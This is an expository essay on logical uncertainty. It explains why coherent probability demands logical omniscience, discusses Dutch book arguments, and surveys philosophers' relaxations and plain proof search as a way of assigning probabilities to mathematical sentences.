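# Judging probabilities for logical sentences without assuming logical omniscience

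## Why can ordinary probability theory not handle unproved mathematics?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about matters that thinking alone could settle, such as whether a large number is prime, what a long computation will output, or whether a conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Researchers ask what probability a reasoner with limited time should give to a statement about such matters, and what would make one answer better than another. The central difficulty is that the usual laws of probability do not allow this kind of doubt. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

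### Sentences, theories and proofs

In logic, a sentence is a statement in a formal language that is true or false as it stands, such as "there are infinitely many primes". "x is prime" is not a sentence, because its truth depends on x. A theory is a consistent set of axioms whose proofs a computer can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and proof by induction.

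A proof is a finite list of lines, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, Peano arithmetic proves 1+1=2 as follows. S(x) means the number after x, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). One axiom gives S(0)+S(0) = S(S(0)+0), and another gives S(0)+0 = S(0). Substituting the second equation into the first gives S(0)+S(0) = S(S(0)), which is 1+1=2. A theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation.

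A sentence is decidable if the theory either proves or refutes it, whether or not anyone has found the proof or refutation, or could. "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is decidable in Peano arithmetic. As Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence*, a program can compute the digit, and Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that terminates. The same sentence about the 10^100th digit is also decidable, though nobody has the computing power to settle it.

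A sentence is independent of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. The classic example is "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which can be written as a sentence about numbers. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory like Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic cannot refute the sentence either, provided its axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers. We may not know whether an unproved conjecture is independent.

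### Two ways of not knowing an output

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and his co-authors, distinguishes logical uncertainty from the familiar kind using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs but still cannot say what it will output. One possible reason, which is the familiar kind of uncertainty, is that the observer does not know the input because it depends on a coin toss that happened out of sight. Thinking longer will not reveal how the coin landed. The observer has to look, and Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for revising the probabilities.

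An observer may also know what a program does but not what it will output. For example, the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and the observer may not have had time to work it out. The observer can find the answer by thinking, without observing anything new. Most practical reasoning involves both this kind of uncertainty and uncertainty about the world, but probability theory has a worked-out account only of the latter.

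### What coherence requires

Write P_n(φ) for the probability that a reasoner gives to the sentence φ on day n, and P(φ) where the day makes no difference. Ordinary probability theory, carried over to sentences, puts three conditions on these numbers, all of which lie between 0 and 1:

1. P(φ) = 1 if the theory proves φ.
2. P(φ) = 0 if the theory refutes φ.
3. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any sentences φ and ψ.

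An assignment of probabilities that meets all three conditions is coherent. ("φ and ψ" and "ψ and φ" count here as the same sentence.) *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) replaces the second condition with a rule that equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, but the two lists allow the same assignments.

The conditions also imply that P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) whenever the theory proves that φ implies ψ. In that case the theory refutes "φ and not ψ", so the second condition gives that sentence probability 0, and the third condition reduces to P(φ) = P(φ and ψ). Applied to ψ, the third condition gives P(ψ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(ψ and not φ). The last term cannot be negative, so P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

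This law is reasonable in everyday cases, since nobody should be more confident of rain with wind than of rain, but it causes trouble in mathematics. Let φ be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that the digit is in fact a 7. The theory then proves φ, so it also proves "if 1+1=2, then φ", since a provable sentence follows from anything. By the law, P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ). Since P(1+1=2) is 1, P(φ) must also be 1, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the theory refutes φ and the coherent value is 0. In both cases, coherence rules out the answer nearly everyone would give, which is about 1/10.

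The first two conditions already imply this result for the digit. The law about implication extends the requirement to sentences that the theory does not decide. If φ and ψ are both undecided, and the only proof that φ implies ψ is a billion pages long, a coherent reasoner must already have P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is Gaifman's, that describes exactly what uncertainty coherence allows. A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's axioms hold. The coherent assignments are exactly those you get by drawing a model at random and taking P(φ) to be the chance that φ is true in it. A theorem holds in every model, so its probability is 1 however the draw is weighted. An independent sentence holds in some models and fails in others, so its probability can be a half or a third. A coherent reasoner can therefore be uncertain whether Peano arithmetic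 is consistent, and later lose that uncertainty, but it can't be uncertain about a digit of π, which the axioms settle.

For this reason, the forum post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* separates assigning (usually coherent) degrees of belief to sentences from predicting under time pressure, where a function that is quick to compute has to estimate the result of a slower one. Coherence suits the first task much better than the second.

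### The Dutch book argument

The best-known reason for keeping coherence comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the probability laws in terms of betting. A reasoner who assigns P(φ) = q regards $q as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and will buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses the reasoner money however things turn out. For example, someone who assigns 0.60 to both "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow" will pay $1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so they lose $0.20 whether or not it rains.

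Coherence gets its standing from two results. Any violation of the probability laws makes a book of this sort possible. The converse also holds, with some care about which bets to allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* recounts that Lehman and Kemeny showed independently in 1955 that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the laws.

Now take a reasoner who prices the digit sentence φ at 0.10, and a bookie who has run the computation and found a 7. The bookie knows one theorem that the reasoner does not, and needs only this:

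- The reasoner sells the bookie, for $0.10, a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true.
- φ is a theorem, so the reasoner pays out $1 and ends $0.90 down.

If the computation had turned up a 3, the bookie would have sold the ticket instead and kept the ten cents. A reasoner who prices a theorem at q loses 1 − q, and one who prices a refutable sentence at q loses q. The loss is zero only if the theorem is priced at 1 or the refutable sentence at 0. To be safe from every bookie, the reasoner therefore has to recognize every theorem. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of one's axioms or beliefs.

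No program can meet even the first two conditions for Peano arithmetic, which are to give probability 1 to all theorems and 0 to all refutable sentences, however much time it takes on each sentence. Suppose that a program C met them and always halted with a probability. We could then write a second program D that runs C on the sentence "D outputs 0", since a standard construction lets a program contain a description of itself. If C returns 1, D outputs 1. If C returns anything else, D outputs 0. C is wrong in both cases. In the first, Peano arithmetic refutes "D outputs 0", but C gave it 1. In the second, Peano arithmetic proves "D outputs 0", but C gave it less than 1.

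Requiring certainty only about truth-functional tautologies does not protect against every Dutch book. These tautologies are sentences such as "S or not S" that are true because of how "and", "or" and "not" work. Another forum post, *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?*, points out that a poker player can use probability theory without being certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, and raises the question of whether the theory demands certainty only about these tautologies. Some textbook versions of the axioms demand no more than that. But as the encyclopedia notes, "if b has F, then something has F" is not a truth-functional tautology, and anyone who bets against it is still sure to lose.

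The smaller demand is also hard to meet. A reader's comment under *dutch books and decision theory* describes n tickets, each on a sentence of the form "p and not q and r", each costing 1 and paying n + 1 if its sentence is true. Buying all of them costs n, so the buyer profits whenever at least one sentence is true. The set is a Dutch book against the seller exactly when "at least one of these n sentences is true" is a tautology. No known method can decide that in time polynomial in n, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. So even a seller who only has to consider elementary logic may be unable to tell whether the tickets guarantee a loss.

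The person with two prices of 0.60 had everything needed to spot the mistake, so it seems fair to call those prices unreasonable. The person who priced the digit at 0.10 lost to someone who knew more. A bookie who has seen a coin land can also beat anyone still pricing heads at 0.50, and nobody calls that bad reasoning. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the coin might have landed the other way, whereas the digit could not have been different, so only the loss on the digit was certain in advance. The reasoner still could not have foreseen it. According to the encyclopedia, if "sure loss" means a loss that one can foresee with present knowledge, then a person can break the probability laws on a hard enough sentence without facing a sure loss.

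The betting standard can also favor baseless certainty. Suppose someone must post a price on a sentence, knowing only that the theory decides it. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, while a blind guess of 0 or 1 might be right. So a person who only wanted to avoid a sure loss would do better to declare, without any grounds, that an uncomputed decimal digit is certainly a 7 than to give that a probability of 1/10. Most people would judge 1/10 more rational, because it reflects what the person knows.

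Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives a smaller and perhaps more telling example. A first-year logic student meets Peirce's Law, "if (if (if p then q) then p), then p", which a four-row truth table shows to be a tautology. The student understands the sentence and knows the method. Pettigrew argues that it is not irrational for the student to be less than certain before starting the table and to grow more confident as each row comes out true, but probabilistic coherence requires certainty from the start.

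### What the probabilities are for

This matters because mathematicians do assign probabilities to unproved sentences. Yuan points out that a reasonable probability for a very large number N to be prime, before anyone has tried dividing it by anything, is about 1/ln N, because the prime number theorem gives that as the density of primes near N. For a number near 10^100, the probability is about 1 in 230. Number theorists also have subtler rules, such as the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics, which give probabilities for statements about class numbers. A class number is a whole number that measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a given number system. The heuristics assign a probability, for instance, to the claim that the largest power of a prime p dividing the class number has a particular value. Each of these claims concerns one particular number system and is either true or false.

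Mathematicians use rules like these in arguments. The Fermat numbers are the numbers 2^(2^n) + 1, and the only known primes among them are the first five: 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. Boklan and Conway, whom Yuan mentions, argued on probabilistic grounds that there are no others. A crude version of such an argument needs only the rule 1/ln N. Under this rule, the chance that the nth Fermat number is prime is about 1/(2^n ln 2), which halves at each step. The chances from n = 5 onwards add up to about 0.09, so there are probably no further Fermat primes. A coherent reasoner could not use this sum, because it would already assign each Fermat number a probability of 0 or 1 of being prime.

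Evidence for conjectures can be indirect and hard to quantify. In 2013, Yitang Zhang announced a proof, published in 2014, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and his co-authors felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but they could not say by how much. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional spaces are spheres. Morgan recalled that experts had no shared view of it until William Thurston made it a special case of a much broader conjecture and found evidence for the broader one. Experts then came to agree that both were true, though nothing Thurston had done bore directly on Poincaré's. Morgan called this paradoxical, but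 it looks ordinary under the law derived above. The experts knew that the broad conjecture implies the narrow one, so as their confidence in the broad one rose, so did the minimum probability they could consistently give the narrow one.

Corfield gives an example of using Bayes' theorem to update confidence in an unproved formula. Someone derives a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off and is 50% confident that it is correct. A friend reports that when the height is 0, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring, a test that a correct formula was bound to pass. If the chance that the formula is wrong and passes anyway is 0.1, then the probability of a pass was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and confidence should rise to 0.5/0.6, about 83%. This update is sensible, but the probabilities were incoherent from the start, because whether a given formula yields a given area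 is a matter of proof, so the pass should already have had probability 1.

People sometimes reason well with probabilities that break the laws of probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a mathematician who has explored some branches of a tree of arguments. Anyone who has explored other branches can offer this mathematician a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Yet human mathematicians seem to handle uncertainty about unproved mathematics about as well as any other kind. If their reasoning is good despite this weakness, something other than immunity to Dutch books must make it good.

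A replacement for coherence must be achievable by a reasoner who has not found most of the proofs, but it must also rule out some probability assignments. Garrabrant and his co-authors say they would distrust anyone who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9. Coherence can't explain that distrust, because the answer 1/10 is also incoherent, and if the digit is a 9, the unfounded answer is closer to the coherent probability of 1. Several writers, including Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014, have proposed requiring P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) only once the reasoner has proved that φ implies ψ. That alone does not settle which probabilities to assign in the meantime, or by what standard 1/10 is the better answer while nobody knows the digit.

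## How have philosophers tried to relax the demand for omniscience?

Philosophers who wanted to apply probability to unproved mathematics have mostly kept the laws of probability but required reasoners to know fewer logical truths. Their proposals differ in which logical truths a reasoner must know to be rational.

To compare them, suppose that φ and ψ are open conjectures and that φ implies ψ, although nobody has proved this. A mathematician assigns probability 0.3 to both being true, 0.3 to only φ being true, 0.1 to only ψ being true and 0.3 to neither being true. This makes P(φ) 0.6 and P(ψ) 0.4. These probabilities are incoherent by the ordinary standard, which requires P(φ) to be no greater than P(ψ) whenever φ implies ψ, even if nobody knows that it does.

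### Probabilities that change through thought alone

I. J. Good, who discussed the problem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), held that a probability can change through thought alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", and in 1977 he wrote about them in connection with computer chess. In chess, both players can see the whole position, and the rules already determine the result of perfect play, but a player's confidence still changes as she works through the moves.

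Garber writes in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that Good suggested this view in several places but seems never to have developed it systematically. Garber reconstructs it as a rule about conditional probability. The probability of ψ given φ is P(φ and ψ) divided by P(φ), which for the mathematician is 0.3/0.6, or one half. When she finds a proof that φ implies ψ, she must raise this figure to 1 and then make her other probabilities as coherent as her knowledge of logic allows. Coherence is then a goal she works toward over time, and her probabilities may be incoherent at any given moment.

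Garber objects that the rule does not settle what she should believe next. She could lower P(φ) to 0.3 and leave P(ψ) at 0.4. She could also keep P(φ) at 0.6 and raise P(ψ) to 0.7, or raise P(φ) to 0.8 and P(ψ) to 0.9. Each choice makes the probability of ψ given φ equal to 1, so a proof of the same implication might lower her confidence in φ, raise it, or leave it unchanged.

L. J. Savage complained that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory of personal probability only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize (quoted in Hacking 2012, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967). If the prize is $10 and the computation costs $50, a blind guess wins $1 on average, while a person who computes the digit ends up $40 poorer. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He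 suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it. Trouble might arise because working out whether a computation is worth its cost also takes thought.

### Tying the laws to what a person knows

Hacking proposed relating the laws of probability to what a person knows. According to the Dutch book argument, it is irrational to accept bets that lose in every possible case, so the argument's force depends on which cases count as possible. The usual argument counts only the logically possible ones. Hacking counts a case as possible for a person if nothing the person knows excludes it. A person then has to be certain of a theorem only once they know it is a theorem.

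For the mathematician, this means that "φ is true and ψ is false" remains a possibility until she learns of the proof. Suppose a bookie sells her a ticket on φ for $0.60 and buys one on ψ from her for $0.40, each ticket paying $1 if its sentence is true. She has paid $0.20 overall. If both sentences are true, the payouts cancel and she loses the $0.20, as she does if both are false. She loses $1.20 if only ψ is true, but gains $0.80 if only φ is true. As far as she knows, this last case could happen, so she does not see the bets as guaranteeing a loss. Once she has seen the proof, she can rule that case out, and the same two bets are a Dutch book.

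De Finetti proved that, with finitely many possibilities, the probabilities safe from such books are exactly the weighted averages of the sentences' truth values in those possibilities, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The mathematician starts with four possibilities for (φ, ψ): (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their weighted averages fill the whole square, so any pair of probabilities between 0 and 1 is allowed, including 0.99 for φ and 0.01 for ψ. The proof removes the corner (1, 0), leaving the triangle in which P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

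Making coherence relative to a person's logical knowledge is much less demanding than requiring omniscience, but Garber had two reservations about it. He thought it preserved too little of the mathematics of probability, and he did not want to base the theory on knowledge, which philosophers find hard to define. De Finetti's theorem partly resolves the first reservation, because a definite set of possibilities still determines a definite set of permitted probabilities. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find out which possibilities a given person has left open.

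### Treating an implication as a sentence one can doubt

Garber came to logical omniscience through a problem about scientific evidence that Clark Glymour raised in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Let h be the theory and e the anomaly. If P(e) is 1, the probability of h given e equals P(h), so it seems the anomaly could not have supported the theory.

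Garber replied that Einstein's confidence grew because he discovered a connection between h and e, not because he learned e. For simplicity, suppose the connection was that h implies e. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as he wrote the theory down. So a theory of probability that leaves out logical learning also gives a poor account of learning in empirical science. Garber also thought it absurd to judge logical and empirical ignorance so differently. He thought someone who doesn't know the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

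Good's rule does not help with the Mercury case. Under the rule, a reasoner who finds the implication raises the probability of e given h to 1, but that probability is already 1 because e is certain, so the finding would change nothing.

Garber's alternative gives probability theory a more modest purpose. He treats it as a pocket calculator for one problem at a time, rather than as a scientific robot with probabilities for everything that science could express. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem, and the calculator treats each as atomic, ignoring its internal structure. These sentences can include h, e and "h implies e". Since the calculator doesn't use the meaning of "h implies e", it can assign the sentence any probability from 0 to 1 without incoherence.

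If that were all, nothing would connect "h implies e" to h and e. Garber therefore adds a condition, which he calls (K*). For the two conjectures it reads:

P(φ and ψ and "φ implies ψ") = P(φ and "φ implies ψ").

The reasoner must assign probability 0 to the case in which φ is true, φ implies ψ, and ψ is false. We would expect at least this much of anyone who understands the word "implies". Garber proved that a reasoner can meet this condition and still be uncertain about almost every implication between sentences of the language. The exceptions are implications from a tautology to a contradiction, which get probability 0.

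The condition restricts the mathematician even before anyone finds the proof, and it restricts her more the more strongly she suspects that φ implies ψ. If her probability for the implication is r, then "φ and not ψ" can have a probability of at most 1 − r, because the implication is false whenever φ is true and ψ is false. It follows that P(φ) can exceed P(ψ) by at most 1 − r. If r is 0, she may give φ and ψ any pair of probabilities, as she could under Hacking's proposal. If r is 0.9, she may give φ at most 0.1 more than ψ, and if r is 1, P(φ) may not exceed P(ψ) at all.

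When she finds the proof, Garber has her conditionalize on "φ implies ψ", which means that her new probability for each sentence is her old probability for it given that φ implies ψ. Suppose that she had split her probabilities like this:

| Case | φ implies ψ | φ does not imply ψ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Only φ true | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only ψ true | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
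| Neither true | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the proof, only the column for "φ implies ψ" matters. She divides its entries by 0.5, so P(φ) falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and P(ψ) rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If she had just crossed out the case "only φ true" and scaled up the other totals, she would have reached about 0.43 and 0.57. The answers differ because she can learn more from the fact that φ implies ψ than that φ is not true alone. In this example, she had thought ψ more likely to be true alone if the implication held.

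Garber gives a similar calculation for old evidence. A scientist is certain of e, gives h and "h implies e" a probability of 0.4 each, and gives the two together a probability of 0.3. When the scientist discovers that h implies e, their confidence in h should rise to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, an increase that the earlier rules could not produce.

But the 0.75 depends on the 0.3. Garber's construction also allows the scientist to give "h, and h implies e" any probability from 0 to 0.4 while keeping the other figures the same, so the discovery could move confidence in h to anywhere from 0 to 1. Garber criticised Good's rule for letting the same proof raise or lower a probability. His own theory also allows both, but unlike Good's rule, it gives exactly one result for each set of starting probabilities. Garber's intuition was that how people change their minds depends on how strongly they had expected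 the implication, a factor Good's rule leaves out.

Garber also worked out that the discovery raises confidence in h exactly when the reasoner considers the implication more likely if h is true than if h is false. That seems a fair assumption about gravity and Mercury, since a true theory of gravity ought to predict the planets' orbits correctly, but it would be a strange one about a hypothesis in biology and Kepler's laws of planetary motion. He could not find an illuminating general description of when the assumption is reasonable.

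Glymour doubted that these probabilities were what mattered most. He agreed that the important step is discovering a connection between theory and evidence, but he wanted to know what kind of connection makes evidence relevant. He considered changes in degrees of belief at best a by-product. Garber replied that one also needs to know how much a given connection should raise confidence, and that Glymour's theory of evidence had no way to measure this.

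Condition (K*) also does not guarantee that "φ implies ψ" means what it appears to mean. As Garber admits, the condition would also hold if the sentence meant "φ and ψ". Further conditions can bring the meaning closer to implication. One could require, for instance, that the probability that A implies B and B implies C never exceed the probability that A implies C. But every added condition limits what the reasoner can be unsure about, and Garber warns that enough of them would bring back something close to omniscience.

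The other difficulty is that Garber still requires certainty about every truth-functional tautology, although no known method can recognize them all quickly. The first-year student who has not finished the truth table for Peirce's Law must be certain of the law from the start, though not of the separate sentence that the law is logically valid. Garber argues that this is consistent because truth and validity are different. Requiring certainty about validity too would remove the student's remaining doubt, but Garber says one could do so with little harm to the theory's scientific uses, where the implications that matter are seldom truth-functional.

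### Limiting the sentences and the deductions

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman restricts both the sentences that receive probabilities and the deductions that the probabilities have to respect. The reasoner works with a limited set of sentences. If a proof that would settle one of them has to use sentences outside the set, the reasoner does not have to take account of that proof.

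The two conjectures show why the restriction on sentences matters. Suppose that the shortest proof that φ implies ψ is a billion pages long, and that the mathematician's stock contains φ, ψ and their simple combinations but none of the lines in between. She can then give φ probability 0.6 and ψ probability 0.4, even though φ implies ψ. But if every line of the proof is added to the stock, and she is required only to be certain of the axioms and of whatever follows in one step from lines she is already certain of, then she must be certain of each line in turn, and therefore that φ implies ψ. Any competent reasoner would accept each step, but to meet the requirement for all of them she would have to know a billion-page proof.

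So asking only for obvious deductions isn't enough unless something also limits how many of them the reasoner must combine. Gaifman's approach provides such a limit and suits people, who consider a few sentences at a time. A drawback is that the same pair of probabilities can be acceptable with one stock of sentences and unacceptable with a larger one, even though the mathematician's evidence about φ and ψ has not changed.

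### Impossible worlds and the value of thinking

Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* returns to Hacking's idea and defends it by asking which possibilities should matter to a rational choice. It is too strict to call a choice irrational whenever an alternative would have turned out better, since that would make every losing bet irrational. Considering all the ways the world could really have been is still too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so the world could not have been one in which only one of them was a protégé of the civil rights organiser Ella Baker, but someone who has never heard of the change of name can reasonably leave that possibility open.

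Pettigrew argues that a person who has not found a proof has the same excuse. A choice is irrational if the person could see, from their own position, that another would be better whatever happens. The relevant worlds are therefore those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. Some of these worlds will be logically impossible. For example, a student who has not finished the truth table for Peirce's Law may include worlds in which it is false, and so can doubt the law itself, whereas Garber's rules allowed doubt only about its validity.

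Pettigrew also avoids defining the worlds by what a person knows, which meets one of Garber's objections to Hacking. He adds an account of learning in which proofs and observations both remove worlds from the set. He does not say in detail what it takes to rule a world out. Bayesians generally leave the corresponding question about observation to others, but here the answer determines how much logic the theory requires. A person who has ruled out nothing, not even worlds where "S" and "not S" are both true, could give every sentence any probability, so it seems that a person could avoid being irrational by not thinking.

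Pettigrew replies that ignorance can be irrational when thinking would be worthwhile. He relies on a theorem that Good published in 1967. Roughly, a person who updates in the Bayesian way never expects to do worse by getting free information before making a choice, and often expects to do better. In Savage's example of a $10 prize for naming a digit of π, a blind guess wins $1 on average and computing the digit wins $10, so the computation is worth up to $9. It would be silly to skip the computation if it cost a cent, but there would be nothing wrong with staying ignorant if it cost $50. An ideal reasoner with unlimited time and memory gives up nothing by thinking, and Pettigrew agrees that such a reasoner should be logically omniscient.

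This gives Savage much of what he asked for, at least where the drawbacks and benefits are as clear as they are for the digit. Mathematical research is harder to judge in this way. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a year on a conjecture has to estimate her chance of success and the value of a proof. Those estimates are partly guesses about logic, so Savage's worry about paradox has more force there.

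### An unfounded 0.99

The proposals of Hacking, Garber, Gaifman and Pettigrew all allow someone to give 0.99 to "the 10^100th digit of π is a 9" for no reason. Hacking's rule leaves ten possibilities open, one for each digit. If the person spreads the remaining 0.01 over the other nine digits, no set of bets loses in all ten possibilities. Giving 0.99 to a 9 and also to a 7 would expose the person to a sure loss, since the digit cannot be both. Garber's calculator can treat the sentence as atomic and so accept any number for it. Gaifman's restriction does not rule out the 0.99 either, because a computation of the digit would pass through sentences far outside any manageable stock. Pettigrew can criticise people who avoid a worthwhile computation, but this one is out of reach. If a proof showed that the digit was a 3, all four proposals would require the person to drop the 0.99.

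A Bayesian might answer that this problem is not specific to logic, since the probability laws also permit someone to give 0.99 to heads on the next toss of an unfamiliar coin. Someone who starts with an odd opinion about a coin will usually change it after watching enough tosses. The person who expects a 9 could likewise compute the first million digits of π and find that only about a tenth of them are 9s. But conditionalizing on those digits changes the probability for the remote digit only if the person already regarded them as relevant to it. Otherwise, the person can stay at 0.99 without breaking any rule.

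In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) make the same general complaint about proposals like Hacking's and list further things to expect of a good reasoner. One is that the probability of a claim should match the rate at which similar claims are true when nothing better is available. The claim about the digit would then get a probability of about 1/10, assuming there is no quick way to guess digits so far out.

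In 1990, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued for stronger requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues credit him with exposing flaws in both Hacking's solution and Garber's arguments, and with naming several other things that a theory of limited reasoners should provide. He thought the standard Dutch book argument was far too demanding. Like Hacking, he wanted a weaker condition on betting, and he hoped that a reasoner who was hard to exploit in practice would also reason well. Garrabrant and colleagues later pursued this idea by considering only betting strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time.

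A condition on long-run betting may be able to do what Hacking's rule cannot. Suppose a person pays $0.99 for a ticket on "this digit is a 9" at one remote position after another. Any single ticket might win, but if 9s keep appearing at about one position in ten, the person will lose on about nine tickets in ten, and the mistake will become visible over many similar sentences.

### The omniscience that remains

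In a 2015 forum post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Scott Garrabrant observed that three common formal approaches to the problem all keep a limited form of logical omniscience. One changes the question by assuming that the reasoner knows every consequence of the axioms, so that only independent sentences remain uncertain, in the hope that this will also teach us something about sentences that are merely unproved. This approach gives every claim about a digit of π probability 0 or 1, so it cannot directly answer the question about the 10^100th digit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, also find that several natural versions of the approach yield probabilities that no program can compute.

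Another approach assumes omniscience only within a finite set of sentences or rules of deduction. Gaifman's restricted stock is one example. Garber's calculator is another when the user enters finitely many sentences, because the user must still know every tautology formed from them. The remaining approach, which includes Pettigrew's impossible worlds, tries to make sense of worlds in which some mathematical truth is false, so that a reasoner can spread probability over them. Pettigrew's reasoner must still avoid every set of bets that loses in all the worlds he has not ruled out, and checking for such a set can require a long computation when there are many sentences.

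*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* points out that keeping some omniscience helps researchers prove that a reasoner behaves well, because they can prove more about a reasoner whose beliefs follow strict laws over some definite domain. Garrabrant instead proposed letting a program run forever and testing whether the probabilities it assigns eventually become good. Any program that searches through all proofs will eventually be right about each decidable sentence, so he suggested giving the program harder sentences as it gets more time and judging it on the whole infinite sequence.

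## Does searching through all proofs already give good probabilities?

The simplest program that searches through all proofs is plain proof search. It needs a theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and a default d, which can be any number from 0 to 1. On day n the program does three things:

1. It lists every string of at most n characters.
2. It checks which of these strings are valid proofs and records the last line of each proof.
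3. When someone asks for the probability of a sentence φ, it answers 1 if it has recorded φ, 0 if it has recorded "not φ", and d if it has recorded neither.

Each day's work is finite, because an alphabet allows only finitely many strings of a given length and a computer can check a proof line by line. But with an alphabet of 20 characters, day 60 means checking about 10^78 strings, so a "day" here is a stage in the program's work, not 24 hours.

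### Three sentences over time

Suppose that d is 1/2 and that we ask the program about three sentences. "1+1=2" is a theorem, "1+1=3" is refutable, and "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is independent. The lengths of the shortest proofs depend on the notation, but say that it takes 60 characters to prove that 1+1=2 and 200 to refute 1+1=3. The answers then run as follows:

| Sentence | Day 59 | Day 60 | Day 200 | Day 1,000,000 |
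|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1+1=3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Peano arithmetic is consistent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row never changes, because there is no proof to find in either direction. Every decidable sentence behaves like one of the first two rows. If the shortest proof of φ has k characters, the program answers 1 from day k onwards, and if the shortest refutation has k characters, it answers 0 from day k onwards. The program never finds both, because the theory is consistent. This holds for any default d. *Logical Induction* describes the version with d = 0, which eventually answers 1 for every theorem and for no other sentence.

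This is consistent with the earlier result that no program can give 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, because that result was about programs that halt with a final answer. Plain proof search gives an answer every day without indicating whether it will change. If the answer is still 0.5 on day 1,000,000, the sentence may be independent, or its shortest proof may have 1,000,001 characters. No program can compute, for each sentence, a day after which the answer will stay the same. If one could, we could run the search until that day and then stop, which would give us a program that the earlier result rules out.

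A program can eventually be right about every decidable sentence, but this is too weak a standard for good probabilities. The program meets it whatever the value of d. A reasoner also meets it if it keeps an unfounded probability of 0.99 that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9 until a proof settles the digit, when nobody needs a probability any more. *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives the example of someone who wants to know which of two programs will run faster on a particular set of data. Running both would settle the question, but the person wants an estimate to avoid running both.

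### Coherence in the limit

A stronger requirement can also cover the independent sentences. A reasoner can't settle these even with unlimited time, but the probabilities it ends up with can still obey the usual laws. A reasoner is coherent in the limit if, as n grows, P_n(φ) approaches some value P_∞(φ) for every sentence φ, and these values together are coherent.

*Logical Induction* gives an example in which a reasoner's probabilities matter even for sentences that no proof will ever settle. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, and a reasoner sells ten $1 tickets on φ at $0.20 each and ten on ψ at $0.30 each. The buyer pays $5 for tickets worth at least $10, because at least one of the sentences is true, although nobody will ever be able to say which tickets win.

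Plain proof search settles on probability 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable sentences and a fixed value d for independent ones. It meets the first two coherence conditions but fails the third, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), whatever d is.

If a sentence φ is independent, so is its negation, since a proof of "not φ" would refute φ and a refutation of "not φ" would prove φ. The probabilities of φ and "not φ" must add up to 1, by the third condition applied to a theorem split into the cases where φ is true and where φ is false. The program settles on d for both, so 2d = 1 and d must be 1/2.

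Suppose that φ, "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" are all independent. The program settles on d for all three, so the third condition becomes d = d + d. This holds only if d = 0, but we have just seen that d must be 1/2.

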